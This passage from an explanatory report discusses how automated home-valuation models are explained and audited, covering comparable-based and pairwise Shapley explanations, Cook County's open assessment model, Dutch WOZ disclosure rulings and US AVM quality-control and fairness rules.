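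In the main test, 330 online participants estimated either house prices or salaries from one to four comparables. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to see the comparables in one of four forms: unadjusted, with a fitted regression line, adjusted at constant rates, or with the stepwise path. Participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true figure.

Participants with the stepwise path had significantly smaller errors and narrower ranges than the others. Constant-rate adjustments did no better than unadjusted comparables, which is surprising because the method is so close to what valuers do. Adding a second comparable helped, but adding a fourth increased errors. Participants did not rate the stepwise display as significantly more helpful or easier to use, and some of the students had found its extra columns overwhelming.

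The test doesn't show that people understood the model better, because the stepwise method produced more accurate adjusted prices in computer tests and participants could have improved their estimates just by copying them. One student said that after a few practice cases he was convinced by the adjusted prices and felt too lazy to open the detailed table. Relying on the adjusted prices is a reasonable way to save time, but it would not catch an error like the one for the three-bathroom apartment.

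Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. All were willing to try AI tools, but one would not trust a prediction without an explanation. They liked changing one feature at a time, which matched how they already worked. Some welcomed the hypothetical homes as extra reference points when real comparables were scarce, but one objected that such homes have no market price and that relying on them could add uncertainty. The objection is sound because those prices come from the model, so they are not independent evidence that the model is right.

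Another professional said that a very large adjustment is questionable because it suggests that the comparable isn't similar enough. Valuers using this rule of thumb would have noticed a problem with the New York model. If they started from a one-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet, they would have to add $700,000 to a price of $816,000 to follow the formula, and few valuers would accept such a comparable.

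### Pairwise Shapley values: one similar home as the baseline

*From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025), a study from the property website Zillow and the University of Notre Dame, applies the same idea to Shapley values. An ordinary Shapley explanation often compares a home with an average over many others, so the reader can't tell what "minus $97,000 for 1,360 square feet" is relative to. The pairwise version uses one similar home as the baseline and divides the difference between the model's two predictions among the features that differ.

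Under the boosted-tree model at the beginning, the invented flat's shorter walk got a share of 20,000 when the baseline was a smaller, more distant flat. Suppose the baseline is instead a flat of 70 square metres, twenty minutes away, which the model values at 230,000. The two flats differ only in the walk, so the walk gets the whole 30,000 gap to the invented flat's 260,000, and floor area gets nothing. A reader can check this by running the model on both flats. If several features differ, the program still averages over orders, but there are fewer orders because identical features drop out.

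Xu and colleagues tested the method on house sales in King County, Washington, using a random forest. For one house of 1,360 square feet, two common ways of replacing missing features put floor area's contribution to the predicted price at −$97,000 and −$316,000. In the pairwise explanation, the house had 430 square feet less than a comparable one, which lowered its predicted price by $27,000, and traffic noise two units lower, which raised it by $38,000. The methods measure different things, so the smallest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate, but only the pairwise explanation gives an owner a comparison they can picture.

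The pairwise shares also had the expected sign more often. For example, additional floor area usually raised the price. Across 500 pairs, the average effect was about $189 per square foot, with a standard deviation of $139. One standard method gave an average of $172 and a standard deviation of $239. Pairs chosen at random gave almost the same figures as pairs of similar homes, so the steadier results in this comparison came from using a single baseline rather than from choosing a similar one. In another test, however, the effects had the expected sign more consistently as the homes became more alike.

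Xu and colleagues report no test with users. They base their claim that the explanations are more intuitive on these calculations and on the method's resemblance to a valuer's work. The resemblance is incomplete because the method compares two predictions and leaves out the comparable's sale price. For the flat of 80 square metres, it would explain the gap between the predictions of 290,000 and 260,000 but would not show that the larger flat sold for only 285,000. The explanation therefore omits the model's error on the comparable, which the valuer's method uses as evidence.

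The choice of baseline matters here, as it does in credit letters. An unusual property may have no close match, and a lender or website could choose a comparable property that makes its valuation look reasonable. An owner should therefore ask to see more than one comparison.

Du, Wang and Peng (2025), in *EXPRESS*, use a language model to turn such comparisons into ordinary sentences for property in Taiwan. Their program gives the language model details of the property being valued and similar homes, but not the calculation of the separate model that set the price, so the sentences may include reasons that did not influence the valuation.

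## Property tax in Cook County and the Netherlands: valuations that owners can challenge

A homeowner can ignore a property website's estimate but must pay tax based on the tax office's valuation. The office has to value every home in its area, including many that haven't sold for decades, and its staff can't look inside most of them. If an owner appeals, the office must defend its valuation of that home. Local governments usually decide how much money they need and then divide the sum among owners, so undervaluing one home raises everyone else's tax.

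Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and the Netherlands both use models to value homes for property tax. The county publishes its whole model, while Dutch municipalities give each owner a file on their own home.

### Measuring whether valuations are fair

Suppose three homes sell soon after the assessor has valued them, and their owners must pay 9,000 in tax between them.

| Sale price | Assessor's value | Ratio | Tax if all values were right | Actual tax |
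|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120,000 | 1.20 | 1,000 | 1,350 |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 2,250 |
| 600,000 | 480,000 | 0.80 | 6,000 | 5,400 |

The owner of the middle home pays 250 too much, although the assessor valued it correctly. Even a complete explanation of that valuation would show no error, because the errors are in the valuations of the other two homes.

Assessors therefore compare many homes at once, using the ratio of assessed value to sale price. The coefficient of dispersion (COD) measures how much the ratios vary:

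COD = 100 × (average distance of the ratios from their median) ÷ median.

Here the median is 1.00 and the distances are 0.20, 0 and 0.20, so the COD is 13.3. The price-related differential (PRD) measures whether cheap and expensive homes get different treatment:

PRD = average ratio ÷ (total assessed value ÷ total sale price).

The average ratio is 1.00, but the valuations total 800,000 and the sale prices 900,000, so the PRD is 1.00 ÷ 0.889, or 1.125. A PRD above 1 suggests that expensive homes have lower ratios than cheap ones, which makes the tax regressive. Under long-standing guidelines from the International Association of Assessing Officers, a professional body, a COD of 5 to 15 is acceptable for most housing, as is a PRD of 0.98 to 1.03. The COD of these three valuations is within its range, but their PRD is too high. If the cheap home had the ratio of 0.80 and the expensive one 1.20,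 the COD would still be 13.3, but the PRD would fall to 0.90.

The PRD also has a small upward bias. Take two identical homes that the assessor correctly values at 200,000. One seller is in a hurry and gets 180,000, and the other is lucky and gets 220,000. The ratios are 1.11 and 0.91, so the PRD is 1.01, although the assessor made no mistake. This is one reason the accepted range extends further above 1 than below it.

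Both measures cover only homes that sold. An assessor could copy recent sale prices into the valuations of those homes and get nearly perfect ratios without correcting the errors for unsold homes nearby. A fair test uses sales that were not used to train the model.

### From a readable method to a published model

In 2017 the *Chicago Tribune* reported in its series *The Tax Divide* that Cook County had for years overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, and that appeals widened the gap. The assessor, Joseph Berrios, lost the 2018 primary to Fritz Kaegi, who took office that December and began publishing the office's models.

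From 2009 to 2017, the years the *Tribune* criticised, the Cook County Assessor's Office used linear regression with a separate formula for each township, so a readable method did not prevent unequal results here either. In 2021 the office switched to boosted trees for the whole county. Its current model for houses and small apartment buildings is much harder to read but much easier to inspect, because the office publishes the code, data and documentation in a public repository, *model-res-avm*.

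The office chose LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, after trying linear models, neural networks and several other methods. LightGBM was consistently the most accurate on test sales and trained almost twice as fast as the others. It also handles categories such as roof type and neighbourhood directly. Among its drawbacks, the office lists that it is "relatively difficult to explain" compared with linear regression.

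### How the model values a home

The office starts with nine years of sales, about 400,000 records with roughly 100 features each. The features include the building's size and age, its location, flood risk, aircraft noise and the date of sale. The office removes outliers and sales that don't reflect the market, such as those between relatives.

To test the model, the office sets aside the most recent 10% of sales and trains it on the earlier ones. It also chooses the training settings by predicting later sales from earlier ones, because an assessor can't use next year's prices. It then calculates the COD, the PRD and other measures for different parts of the county and types of property. Once staff are satisfied, they retrain the model on all the sales.

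To value a home that hasn't sold, the program predicts the price it would sell for on 1 January of the assessment year. It makes this prediction for about 1.1 million records. Each tree sorts the home by its features until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which holds a dollar amount. The prediction is the sum of these amounts. In a teaching example with data from Ames, Iowa, the Cook County Assessor's Office follows one house through ten trees. The first contributes $184,306, the second adds $3,322, and the remaining eight make smaller corrections that bring the total to about $199,000, compared with the actual sale price of $189,900.

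The office adjusts the model's predictions before it sends owners their notices. It averages the predictions for nearly identical townhouses in a complex, so that they all get the same value. It usually rounds values to the nearest $1,000 to signal that they are estimates. Staff then review the values by hand.

### Explaining one value to its owner

The office computes SHAP values for every home but doubts that they help most owners, writing that they "aren't intuitive to the average person". SHAP values add up to the model's prediction, which may differ from the assessed value after averaging and hand review. If a reviewer changed a home's value, the owner would also need the reviewer's reason.

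Owners usually ask which comparable sales the office used. All 400,000 sales helped to shape the model's trees, whereas a valuer starts from a few similar homes, so the office devised a way to find comparables afterwards. Two homes that end in the same leaf of a tree are similar in the features that tree considers. The program counts the trees in which a sold home shares a leaf with the home being valued, and lists the sold homes with the highest counts. Features that predict prices well appear in more splits and so count for more, without a valuer having to decide how much a difference in age matters compared with one in plot size.

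The table shows some of the Ames homes. The second-to-last column gives the number of shared leaves the office published. The last column counts the trees that contribute the same dollar amount to both homes, according to another table in the same example.

| Home | Living area, sq ft | Lot, sq ft | Built | Sale price | Shared leaves, as published | Trees with equal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
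| Being valued | 1,629 | 13,830 | 1997 | $189,900 | – | – |
| No. 3 | 1,604 | 9,978 | 1998 | $195,500 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| No. 62 | 1,661 | 12,137 | 1998 | $224,900 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| No. 84 | 1,571 | 7,837 | 1993 | $178,000 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| No. 48 | 1,675 | 15,263 | 1959 | $173,000 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| No. 55 | 1,694 | 10,475 | 2008 | $245,350 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The two columns should agree. Different leaves can hold equal amounts, but they are unlikely to do so this often, so the published counts probably contain a mistake. It does little harm in a teaching example, where home 3 ranks first or joint first either way. One advantage of publishing is that anyone can find such a mistake by comparing two tables.

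Homes that share many leaves are similar by the model's measure, but buyers may value them differently. The office calls homes 3 and 62 nearly identical to the target, but one sold for 3% more than it and the other for 18% more. The difference may come from something the model can't take into account. In Cook County itself, staff can see only the outside of buildings, so the model has no information on kitchens or other interior features beyond building permits. It also leaves out the property's condition, because over 98% of the county's records list the same condition. An owner with a rotting floor may therefore have an excellent reason to appeal that neither the SHAP values nor the comparables would reveal.

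The documentation also shows that the model uses neighbourhood income, which the office mentions when explaining why crime rates would add little accuracy. Income may well predict prices, but it can be a proxy for race, and an owner can't correct a neighbourhood's average.

Since 2024, the Cook County Assessor's Office has been developing *HomeVal* (2024), a report for individual owners that it still describes as experimental. The report shows a home's recorded characteristics and the sales that mattered most in valuing it. The characteristics are probably more useful to owners, because judging the sales requires some knowledge of the other houses.

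### What publishing the code makes possible

The repository includes the input data and instructions for repeating the valuation. A researcher can remove neighbourhood income, retrain the model and measure how the PRD changes. A journalist with a programmer's help can check whether the office rounds values and averages townhouses as it describes. An owner could not do these checks with only a notice about one home.

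Few owners will do it from the code either. The Cook County Assessor's Office's repository page shows that users have copied the code about 20 times, while the model values over a million properties. That isn't necessarily a failure, because one competent outsider who finds a systematic error helps everyone it affects. But publication doesn't guarantee that such an outsider exists and takes an interest.

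Published code also covers only part of the process. An outsider who runs it gets the model's values, but not the changes that staff make by hand or the reductions that owners win on appeal. Suppose the model valued all three homes in the earlier example correctly, and only the owner of the 600,000 home appealed and had its value reduced to 480,000. The ratios would be 1.00, 1.00 and 0.80, and the PRD would rise from 1.00 to 1.08, so the tax would be regressive even though the model was fair. Since the *Tribune* had found that appeals widened the gap, an audit should compare the ratios before and after appeals.

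### The Dutch WOZ value

Dutch municipalities value every property each year under the Wet waardering onroerende zaken (WOZ), the law on valuing real estate. The WOZ value is an estimate of the property's market value on 1 January of the previous year, and it affects several taxes and some rents. Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), a report from the body that supervises the valuations, counts 9.5 million properties. Home values rose by an average of 10.6% in the 2026 round.

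An owner who disagrees can object to the municipality and then go to court. To decide whether this is worthwhile, they can look at a valuation report. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën van 22 november 2025* (2025), a finance ministry regulation, sets new contents for this report from the 2027 values onwards, although many owners received one that already complied in 2026. It must include:

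- the home's floor area, plot area, year of construction and outbuildings;
- any less measurable features that the municipality used, such as maintenance, quality and location, with its rating of each;
- the comparable homes it used, with their features, sale dates, sale prices, and prices adjusted to the valuation date.

If there are more than about three comparables, the municipality may list some and supply the rest on request. The owner can also ask for the land-value tables, which show how the price per square metre falls as a plot gets larger. Many municipalities also have an "accountability document" that describes their method in general terms and is the same for every home in the municipality.

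The regulation also requires municipalities to check the facts with owners before setting a value. They must do so after every sale, and at least every five years for features such as maintenance. Most objections concern wrongly recorded features, so these checks should prevent many disputes. They also give municipalities information that Cook County's model lacks, such as whether a kitchen is worn out.

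### The ruling of 17 August 2018

The right to check more than the report comes from a dispute over a parsonage. *Van black box naar glass box*, an Erasmus University study (Kastelein, 2023), describes how the owner asked for the land-value table before the hearing on the objection, but the municipality supplied it only on appeal. The municipality argued that the WOZ law limited what an owner could demand, and that its software didn't let staff look up the table at the time of the objection.

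Suppose the table sets the first 200 square metres of a plot at €400 each and the next 200 at €150. A plot of 300 square metres is then worth €95,000, and a plot of 250 is worth €87,500. An owner who knows the table can check whether the municipality applied it to their own plot and to the comparables. The appeal court in 's-Hertogenbosch noted that in this case nobody could blindly trust the official to have applied it properly.

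The Supreme Court ruled for the owner on disclosure. When a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, and the person affected wants to check it, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions behind it transparent and verifiable. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the two sides would have unequal positions in the proceedings. A municipality doesn't normally have to hand over documents it can't consult, but it can't use its own software as an excuse for being unable to explain a valuation. The court took the wording from a 2017 decision of the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, about a program that calculated nitrogen emissions for farm permits.

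The ruling did not lower the valuation. The lower courts had found that the municipality had shown the value was not too high, so the owner got only legal costs. An owner can therefore win the right to check a calculation without getting a lower value.

### How later courts applied it

Most of the later cases Kastelein collects are about what belongs in the file. In 2020 a court in Gelderland held that the municipality should have disclosed its ratings for quality, maintenance and similar features. Without them, the owner could not compare their own judgement of the home with the municipality's. That October, a court in central Netherlands reached the same conclusion about ratings and land tables, but left the value unchanged because the municipality had shown it was not too high.

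Courts have been less consistent about indexation, the adjustment of old sale prices to the valuation date. If a comparable home sold for €300,000 and prices rose by 5% before the valuation date, its adjusted price is €315,000. At 3% it would be €309,000, so the rate can decide a case. In May 2021 a court required the municipality of Westerveld to support its rate with sales of comparable homes. Five months later, another court accepted a trend that a program had calculated from all suitable sales, and allowed the valuer to rely partly on experience.

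Some courts required less of municipalities. One thought it was enough to offer the owner an appointment to inspect the documents. In 2020 the Amsterdam appeal court accepted that the municipality of Castricum didn't have to supply data it said it couldn't access. Kastelein thinks this partly contradicts the Supreme Court. The criticism seems right, because municipalities would have a reason to leave the data with a software supplier if that let them escape the duty to supply it.

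Owners' representatives base a standard request on the 2018 wording. In one letter, quoted in Gerechtshof Arnhem-Leeuwarden's *ECLI:NL:GHARL:2024:3213* (2024), the representative asks for the land table, the quality and location ratings of every home in the comparison, how the valuer adjusted for differences, and the indexation rate. With all four, an owner could reconstruct most of a comparison by hand.

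### The supervisor's part

The Waarderingskamer examines whole sets of valuations, which an individual owner can't do. For the 2026 round it selected 80 of the 342 municipalities for closer study and used its own model to help check the results. About 15 had to repeat all or part of the examination because their valuations or data were not good enough. Two could not publish their values until 31 March.

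It also limits how municipalities may use complex models. In 2023 the Waarderingskamer conceded that AI valuations suffer from their reputation as black boxes, and encouraged municipalities to use them as a check on their main model. The Waarderingskamer's *AI handreiking voor de WOZ-uitvoering* (2026) is more favourable to AI but keeps the same limit. Municipalities must be able to explain how they reached a decision, what part AI played in it and who is responsible.

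Objections have fallen from 8.0% of homes in 2023 to 2.5% in 2026. The supervisor attributes most of the latest fall to fewer objections from firms that file for owners in return for the legal costs they recover, and its figures support this. The government has reduced the amount these firms can recover.

| Homes under objection | April 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Through "no cure, no pay" firms | 152,000 | 36,000 |
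| All others | 133,000 | 184,000 |
| Total | 285,000 | 220,000 |

Objections without such a firm rose by about 38%. Some of these owners might have used a firm in earlier years, and others may have reacted to the large increase in values. The lower total number of objections doesn't show that owners find the valuations more convincing.

The supervisor also reports that objections in 2025 changed the value of fewer than 1% of homes, and takes this as a sign of stability. But owners rarely object to a value that is too low, so the small share of changes is weak evidence of accuracy. Values that are too low also shift tax to the owners' neighbours.

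### What owners still cannot check

In *Sinds de invoering van de Wet WOZ zijn er zoveel WOZ problemen*, a response to the 2025 consultation on the new report, a homeowner in 's-Hertogenbosch writes that owners still cannot recompute a value because the report gives only some of the inputs and no formula. For example, an owner may read that the municipality rates their maintenance as poor without learning how many euros that rating takes off the value.

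The homeowner also objects that the municipality calculates the value with one program but defends it in court with a separate table of comparables from a second valuer, who uses different inputs. If the table gives a higher figure, by the homeowner's account, the judge concludes that the value is not too high and doesn't examine the program. The homeowner compares this to checking a supermarket bill against another supermarket's receipt.

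This is one person's view after ten years of litigation, but the outcomes in Kastelein's cases fit it. The courts' approach has a reasonable defence: owners are legally entitled to a value that matches the market, not to a particular formula, and a faulty calculation that produces the right price costs nobody anything. That defence is weaker when fairness between neighbours matters. If the program undervalues all but one house on a street by 10%, a judge who looks only at the market price will approve the correct value for the remaining house, and its owner will pay too much tax compared with the neighbours.

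### Open code and a case file

Tanashkina, Tanashkin and colleagues (2025), in *Modern approaches to building interpretable models of the property market*, take a stricter view than either system. Three of the four work at the cadastral valuation centre for Primorye in Russia's far east, where valuations also determine taxes. They argue that if a valuer uses a black box, the office will find it almost impossible to explain to an ordinary person how it valued their property. With an interpretable model, people can see which factors affect the valuation and check the entries for their own property, and the office can more easily defend its valuations in court.

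Their models are more flexible than plain linear regression. For land, they fit a regression and then adjust each prediction using the regression's errors on nearby plots. If the regression was about 100 roubles per square metre too low for those plots, they add about that much. For flats, they turn the splits of small decision trees into if-then rules and keep the useful ones as extra terms in a regression. An owner can check whether a rule applies to their flat and what it adds.

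Post-hoc explanations have a particular weakness in tax because people expect one rule for everyone. In the boosted-tree example at the beginning, 20 extra square metres added 40,000 to a flat far from the station and 60,000 to one close by. SHAP would correctly assign different amounts to the same floor area, but one of the owners would probably suspect a mistake. LIME produces a separate formula for each home. These formulas may be useful for finding faults in a model, but a tax office could hardly present a million of them as its valuation rule.

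Cook County and the Netherlands also differ in who can examine how homes are valued. Anyone can download the county's model. The city of The Hague (Gemeente Den Haag) holds that the general freedom of information law doesn't cover information requested to check WOZ valuations, even if the WOZ law doesn't mention that information by name. In the city's view, the information falls under a provision that allows disclosure of a valuation's underlying data only to the person who received the valuation. A researcher who wants to know whether the city undervalues expensive homes can't use that provision to collect thousands of files.

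Outsiders could calculate the COD and PRD without seeing any code, because both measures require only values and sale prices. The Netherlands publishes the WOZ value of every home online, so outsiders there would need only enough sale prices. If the PRD were 1.10, however, they would need the model to find out whether the cause was a missing feature, poor data or the land-value table.

The homeowner from 's-Hertogenbosch suggests an online calculator like the one the Dutch tax office provides for vehicle tax. Owners would enter their home's features and get its value. They could change a maintenance rating or correct a floor area and see the effect in euros, even if the values came from a boosted-tree model. Cook County could build the same tool from code it has already published.

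## The US rule on automated valuations: quality control without a right to an explanation

Anyone can download the model that values Cook County homes for property tax, but a bank lending against one of those homes may use a model that the owner can't inspect. Since October 2025, US lenders have had to control the quality of the automated models they use to value homes, but they don't have to explain those models to borrowers.

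### Where a model enters a mortgage

For home loans of $400,000 or less, federal rules let a bank replace the appraiser's report with a less formal "evaluation", which often relies on an AVM. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and turn them into securities, also waive the appraisal for some other loans. *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024) describes the process. The lender submits the agreed purchase price, or its own estimate of the home's value if the borrower is refinancing. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac tests the figure with its internal models, which may include an AVM, and waives the appraisal if the figure is acceptable. A buyer who has agreed to pay somewhat too much may therefore get no warning.

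Lenders also use AVMs after making a loan, for example to decide whether to change its terms or reduce a home equity line of credit. Suppose a lender allows total debt of up to 80% of a home's value. Someone who owns a $400,000 home and owes $250,000 on the mortgage can have a credit line of up to $70,000. If the model values the home at $370,000, the limit falls to $46,000, so a 7.5% error reduces the credit line by about a third.

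A valuation that is too high can harm the owner later. If the model values the same home at $440,000, a lender might offer a new mortgage of $352,000, which is 88% of the $400,000 the home would actually sell for. If prices then fell by 15%, the owner would owe $12,000 more than the home was worth and would have to pay the difference in order to sell.

### The five quality-control factors

Congress called for quality standards for automated valuation models (AVMs) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but six federal agencies didn't adopt the rule until July 2024. It covers lenders and issuers of mortgage securities when they use an AVM to value a borrower's main home for a credit decision or for certain decisions about securities. These firms must have policies, practices, procedures and control systems designed to meet the five aims in the table. The agencies prescribe no particular checks, so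 the examples are only illustrations.

| Aim | A check that would serve it |
|---|---|
| A high level of confidence in the estimates | Compare last quarter's estimates with later sale prices |
| Protection against manipulation of data | Log who changed a home's floor area before the model ran |
| Seeking to avoid conflicts of interest | Stop loan officers who earn commission from choosing the model |
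| Random sample testing and reviews | Have appraisers value 200 homes chosen at random |
| Compliance with nondiscrimination laws | Compare the model's errors across neighbourhoods |

Congress set the first four aims and the agencies added the last. The agencies acknowledge in the Federal Register (2024) that AVMs involve less human discretion than appraisals and could reduce bias. But a model can also repeat past discrimination in its data, and one biased model can affect very many homes. Some commenters thought the addition unnecessary because discrimination was already illegal. One argued that an AVM has no data on the racial make-up of a neighbourhood, which is a weak defence because location and nearby sale prices can carry much of the same information, as the Boston data showed.

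The rule sets no maximum error, sample size or measure of fairness. The agencies said this was because technology changes quickly and lenders differ in size and risk. Some commenters had asked for minimum tests or standard confidence scores. Small lenders complained that they can't see a vendor's data or method and make too few loans to test the results. If a credit union makes ten loans a year in mainly Black neighbourhoods, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10%, the average error over ten homes has a standard error of about 3%. The credit union could hardly tell a real undervaluation of 5% from chance.

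The agencies answered that lenders can get help from vendors and outside testers but remain responsible for the result. A lender that buys its valuations therefore depends heavily on what the vendor supplies. One vendor, Cotality, describes its quarterly tests for clients in *Ensuring transparency and trust in home valuation* (2025). The tests cover 500,000 to a million sales, and the model has no access to the sales activity on the home it is valuing. Each estimate comes with a confidence score and a "forecast standard deviation". If that deviation is 10% and errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of homes valued at $400,000 should sell for between $360,000 and $440,000.

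A lender could have all these figures without knowing how the model reached any particular value, although Cotality claims that the rule signals the end of "black box" algorithms in consumer finance. The figures still show a validator how often the model is wrong and by how much, and a borrower could use the range when deciding whether to pay for an appraisal. One commenter wanted a definition of AVMs that would tell consumers how uncertain the estimates are. The agencies declined, because this would have departed too far from the statute's wording.

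The rule doesn't apply when a lender uses an AVM only to monitor existing loans or to check a finished appraisal. It also doesn't apply when an appraiser consults one, because appraisers must be able to support their conclusions independently. Borrowers may find the rule hard to enforce. A commenter feared that borrowers would sue under the Truth in Lending Act, and the CFPB replied that the rule's authority comes from a different statute.

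### What changed in 2026

The rule appears to be intact. The OCC's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), a bulletin to banks about the rule, carried no notice of withdrawal in July 2026. But the law and guidance around the rule have changed. The agencies defended the rule's lack of detail partly by citing their model risk guidance, which bank regulators shortened in April. The requirement to comply with nondiscrimination laws is also weaker since the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, although the Fair Housing Act still covers home valuations.

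AVM use may grow. *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an executive order the president signed on 13 March 2026, directs the agencies to consider wider use of alternative valuation models and artificial intelligence, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026). In August three lenders' associations asked regulators to raise the $400,000 limit to $625,000 and adjust it every year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026). They also asked for the appraisal guidelines to follow the new model guidance.

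Five appraisers' organisations objected in a letter of 1 September, *Modernizing Mortgage Valuation Practices Consistent with Safety, Soundness, and Consumer Protection* (Appraisal Institute, 2026). They give the lenders' figure as $650,000. They want evidence on what happened after regulators raised the limit from $250,000 in 2019, and warn that AVMs perform poorly on rural, new and unusual homes and in areas where few homes sell. Appraisers would lose work if the limit rose, but their request for evidence is reasonable. Their statement that evaluations have "no official regulation or standards" goes too far, because evaluations must be consistent with safe and sound banking and the AVM rule covers the models used in them.

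### A copy of the value, without the method

When a person applies for a loan secured by a first mortgage on a home, Regulation B requires the lender to send them a copy of every appraisal and other written valuation it obtains for the application. The lender must send each copy promptly once the valuation is complete, and no later than three business days before the loan closes. This requirement covers an AVM's written estimate but not the method used to produce it, which the vendor may keep secret.

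The right to a copy has two further gaps. A home equity line usually ranks behind the main mortgage, so the owner whose limit fell to $46,000 would normally not have this right. And when Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac waives an appraisal, the lender may never receive the model's estimate. One commenter wanted the two companies to give borrowers any valuation used to support a waiver, but the agencies considered this outside the rule's scope. Lenders told the agencies that they can't check the two companies' models because the companies treat their data, analysis and tests as proprietary.

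The duty to give reasons for a refusal does little to explain the valuation. The CFPB's sample letter includes the reason "value or type of collateral not sufficient". That can be accurate and specific enough for the letter, but the applicant learns only that the home's value was the problem. A US borrower may be refused a mortgage and receive only a figure for the home's value, whereas a Dutch owner can check the valuation report behind a tax bill.

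### Asking for reconsideration

A borrower who thinks a valuation is wrong can ask the lender for a "reconsideration of value". In July 2024 five agencies described the process in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Reconsiderations of Value of Residential Real Estate Valuations*. The borrower can point out a comparable sale that the valuation missed, or a mistake about the home. The lender can then ask whoever prepared the valuation to reassess it, have another appraiser review it, or order a second valuation. If an appraisal falls below the minimum standards and nobody corrects it, the lender can't use it in the credit decision.

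The guidance lists policies that lenders "may consider", such as telling borrowers early enough how to raise concerns and setting deadlines for a reply. It gives borrowers no right to a new valuation. It covers both AVMs and appraisals, but the process suits appraisals much better. An appraiser's report describes the home and the comparable sales, so a borrower can see that it lists two bathrooms instead of three. The copy of an AVM's estimate may not contain those details. A vendor can correct a bathroom count and run the model again, but the lender would have to bring in a person to reconsider the relevance of a sale across the road.

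The guidance still stood in 2026. The Federal Reserve's letter on the subject was still posted in July, and the OCC's notice to banks, *Real Estate Appraisals* (2024), showed no sign of withdrawal in September. But the Federal Housing Administration, which insures many first-time buyers' mortgages, withdrew its own policy in March 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FHA rescinds reconsideration of value policies on appraisals* (2025). WBK's law firm summary, *FHA Rescinds Appraisal Mortgagee Letters*, explains that this ended a uniform process for borrowers' requests.

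The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law on 11 July 2026, directs federal housing agencies to develop consistent procedures for reconsiderations and second appraisals, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Insights* (2026). These procedures could help borrowers considerably if they require lenders to disclose the facts an AVM used.

### Large errors and errors in one direction

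A model can treat neighbourhoods unequally by making larger errors in some than in others, or by consistently undervaluing homes in some. In this invented example, four homes in each neighbourhood sell for $200,000.

| Neighbourhood | Model's errors | Average size | Average with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | −4%, +4%, −4%, +4% | 4% | 0 |
| East | −12%, +12%, −12%, +12% | 12% | 0 |
| South | −6%, −6%, −6%, −6% | 6% | −6% |

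Only South's valuations are biased. But mortgage lenders generally lend against the price or the valuation, whichever is lower, so errors don't cancel out for buyers. If they lend 80% of that amount, the two undervalued buyers in East can each borrow $19,200 less than they planned, and the two overvalued buyers gain nothing. Every buyer in South can borrow $9,600 less. The average reduction is $9,600 in both places. A lender that tests only for bias would miss the harm in East, and one that tests only the spread of the errors would miss it in South.

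In 2020 the Urban Institute, a Washington research centre, reported that automated valuation models made larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones. Lower house prices can explain part of such a gap, since an error of $20,000 is 10% of a $200,000 home but 5% of a $400,000 one. The gap still matters to borrowers, because the deposit and the loan depend on the percentage error.

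Evidence on whether valuations run high or low in minority areas comes mainly from human appraisals. In the opinion article *Fair housing advocacy*, Goldstein and Squires (2026) cite national figures from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Appraisals below the sale price were more common in minority areas, and appraisals above it were more common in white areas. Goldstein and Squires found the same pattern in metropolitan Atlanta from 2013 to 2023. The article gives no percentages, so readers can't tell from it how large the gap is.

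This pattern is consistent with racial or ethnic bias. Goldstein and Squires argue that nothing else could explain it, but there are other possibilities. Appraisers rely on past sales, so their figures will lag where prices are rising fast or few homes sell, and such areas may not be spread evenly by race. Both gaps narrowed from around 2020 or 2021, which Goldstein and Squires link to public attention and federal action. But the federal task force on appraisal bias began only in June 2021, and the housing market was also changing sharply. The FHFA has published no annual figures after 2023. The ROAD to Housing Act orders a study, due within 240 days, of whether the government should collect and publish appraisal data.

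Appraisals are also an unreliable standard for judging AVMs. *The Architecture of Trust* (Teikari, Jarrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 8,531 homes that different appraisers had valued about 82 days apart on average. The appraisers' figures for floor area differed by more than 100 square feet in a quarter of cases, and their ratings of a home's condition agreed only 32% of the time. The paper also cites Fannie Mae research in which knowing the agreed price made appraisers considerably more likely to value the home at or above it. An AVM that isn't given the agreed price avoids this particular influence.

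Sale prices are a better test of accuracy, but they can't show whether a valuation is fair. If buyers pay less for homes in Black neighbourhoods because of prejudice, a model that predicts those prices perfectly passes the lower price on to the next owner who wants to borrow. Comparing errors by neighbourhood, as in the table, would not reveal this bias because the model would have no errors to compare.

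### Explaining a valuation with a second model

When lenders or borrowers can't examine a valuation method, someone can train a second model, called a surrogate model, to imitate its results and then explain the surrogate. *Consistency, Interpretability, and Governance of Automated Valuation Models*, a Spanish preprint from August 2026, tested this on 4,132 market values set by professionals. The surrogate was a boosted-tree model built with LightGBM, the program that Cook County uses. According to SHAP, location accounted for 55.5% of the surrogate's predictions' variation from the baseline.

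On homes that the surrogate had not seen, its R-squared was 0.64. This measure compares the surrogate's squared errors with the spread of the values it tries to reproduce:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average value).

A score of 1 means perfect imitation, and a surrogate that always gave the average value would score 0. Here the mean squared error was 36% of the variance in the professional values. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so if those values had a standard deviation of €100,000, the surrogate's typical error would be about €60,000.

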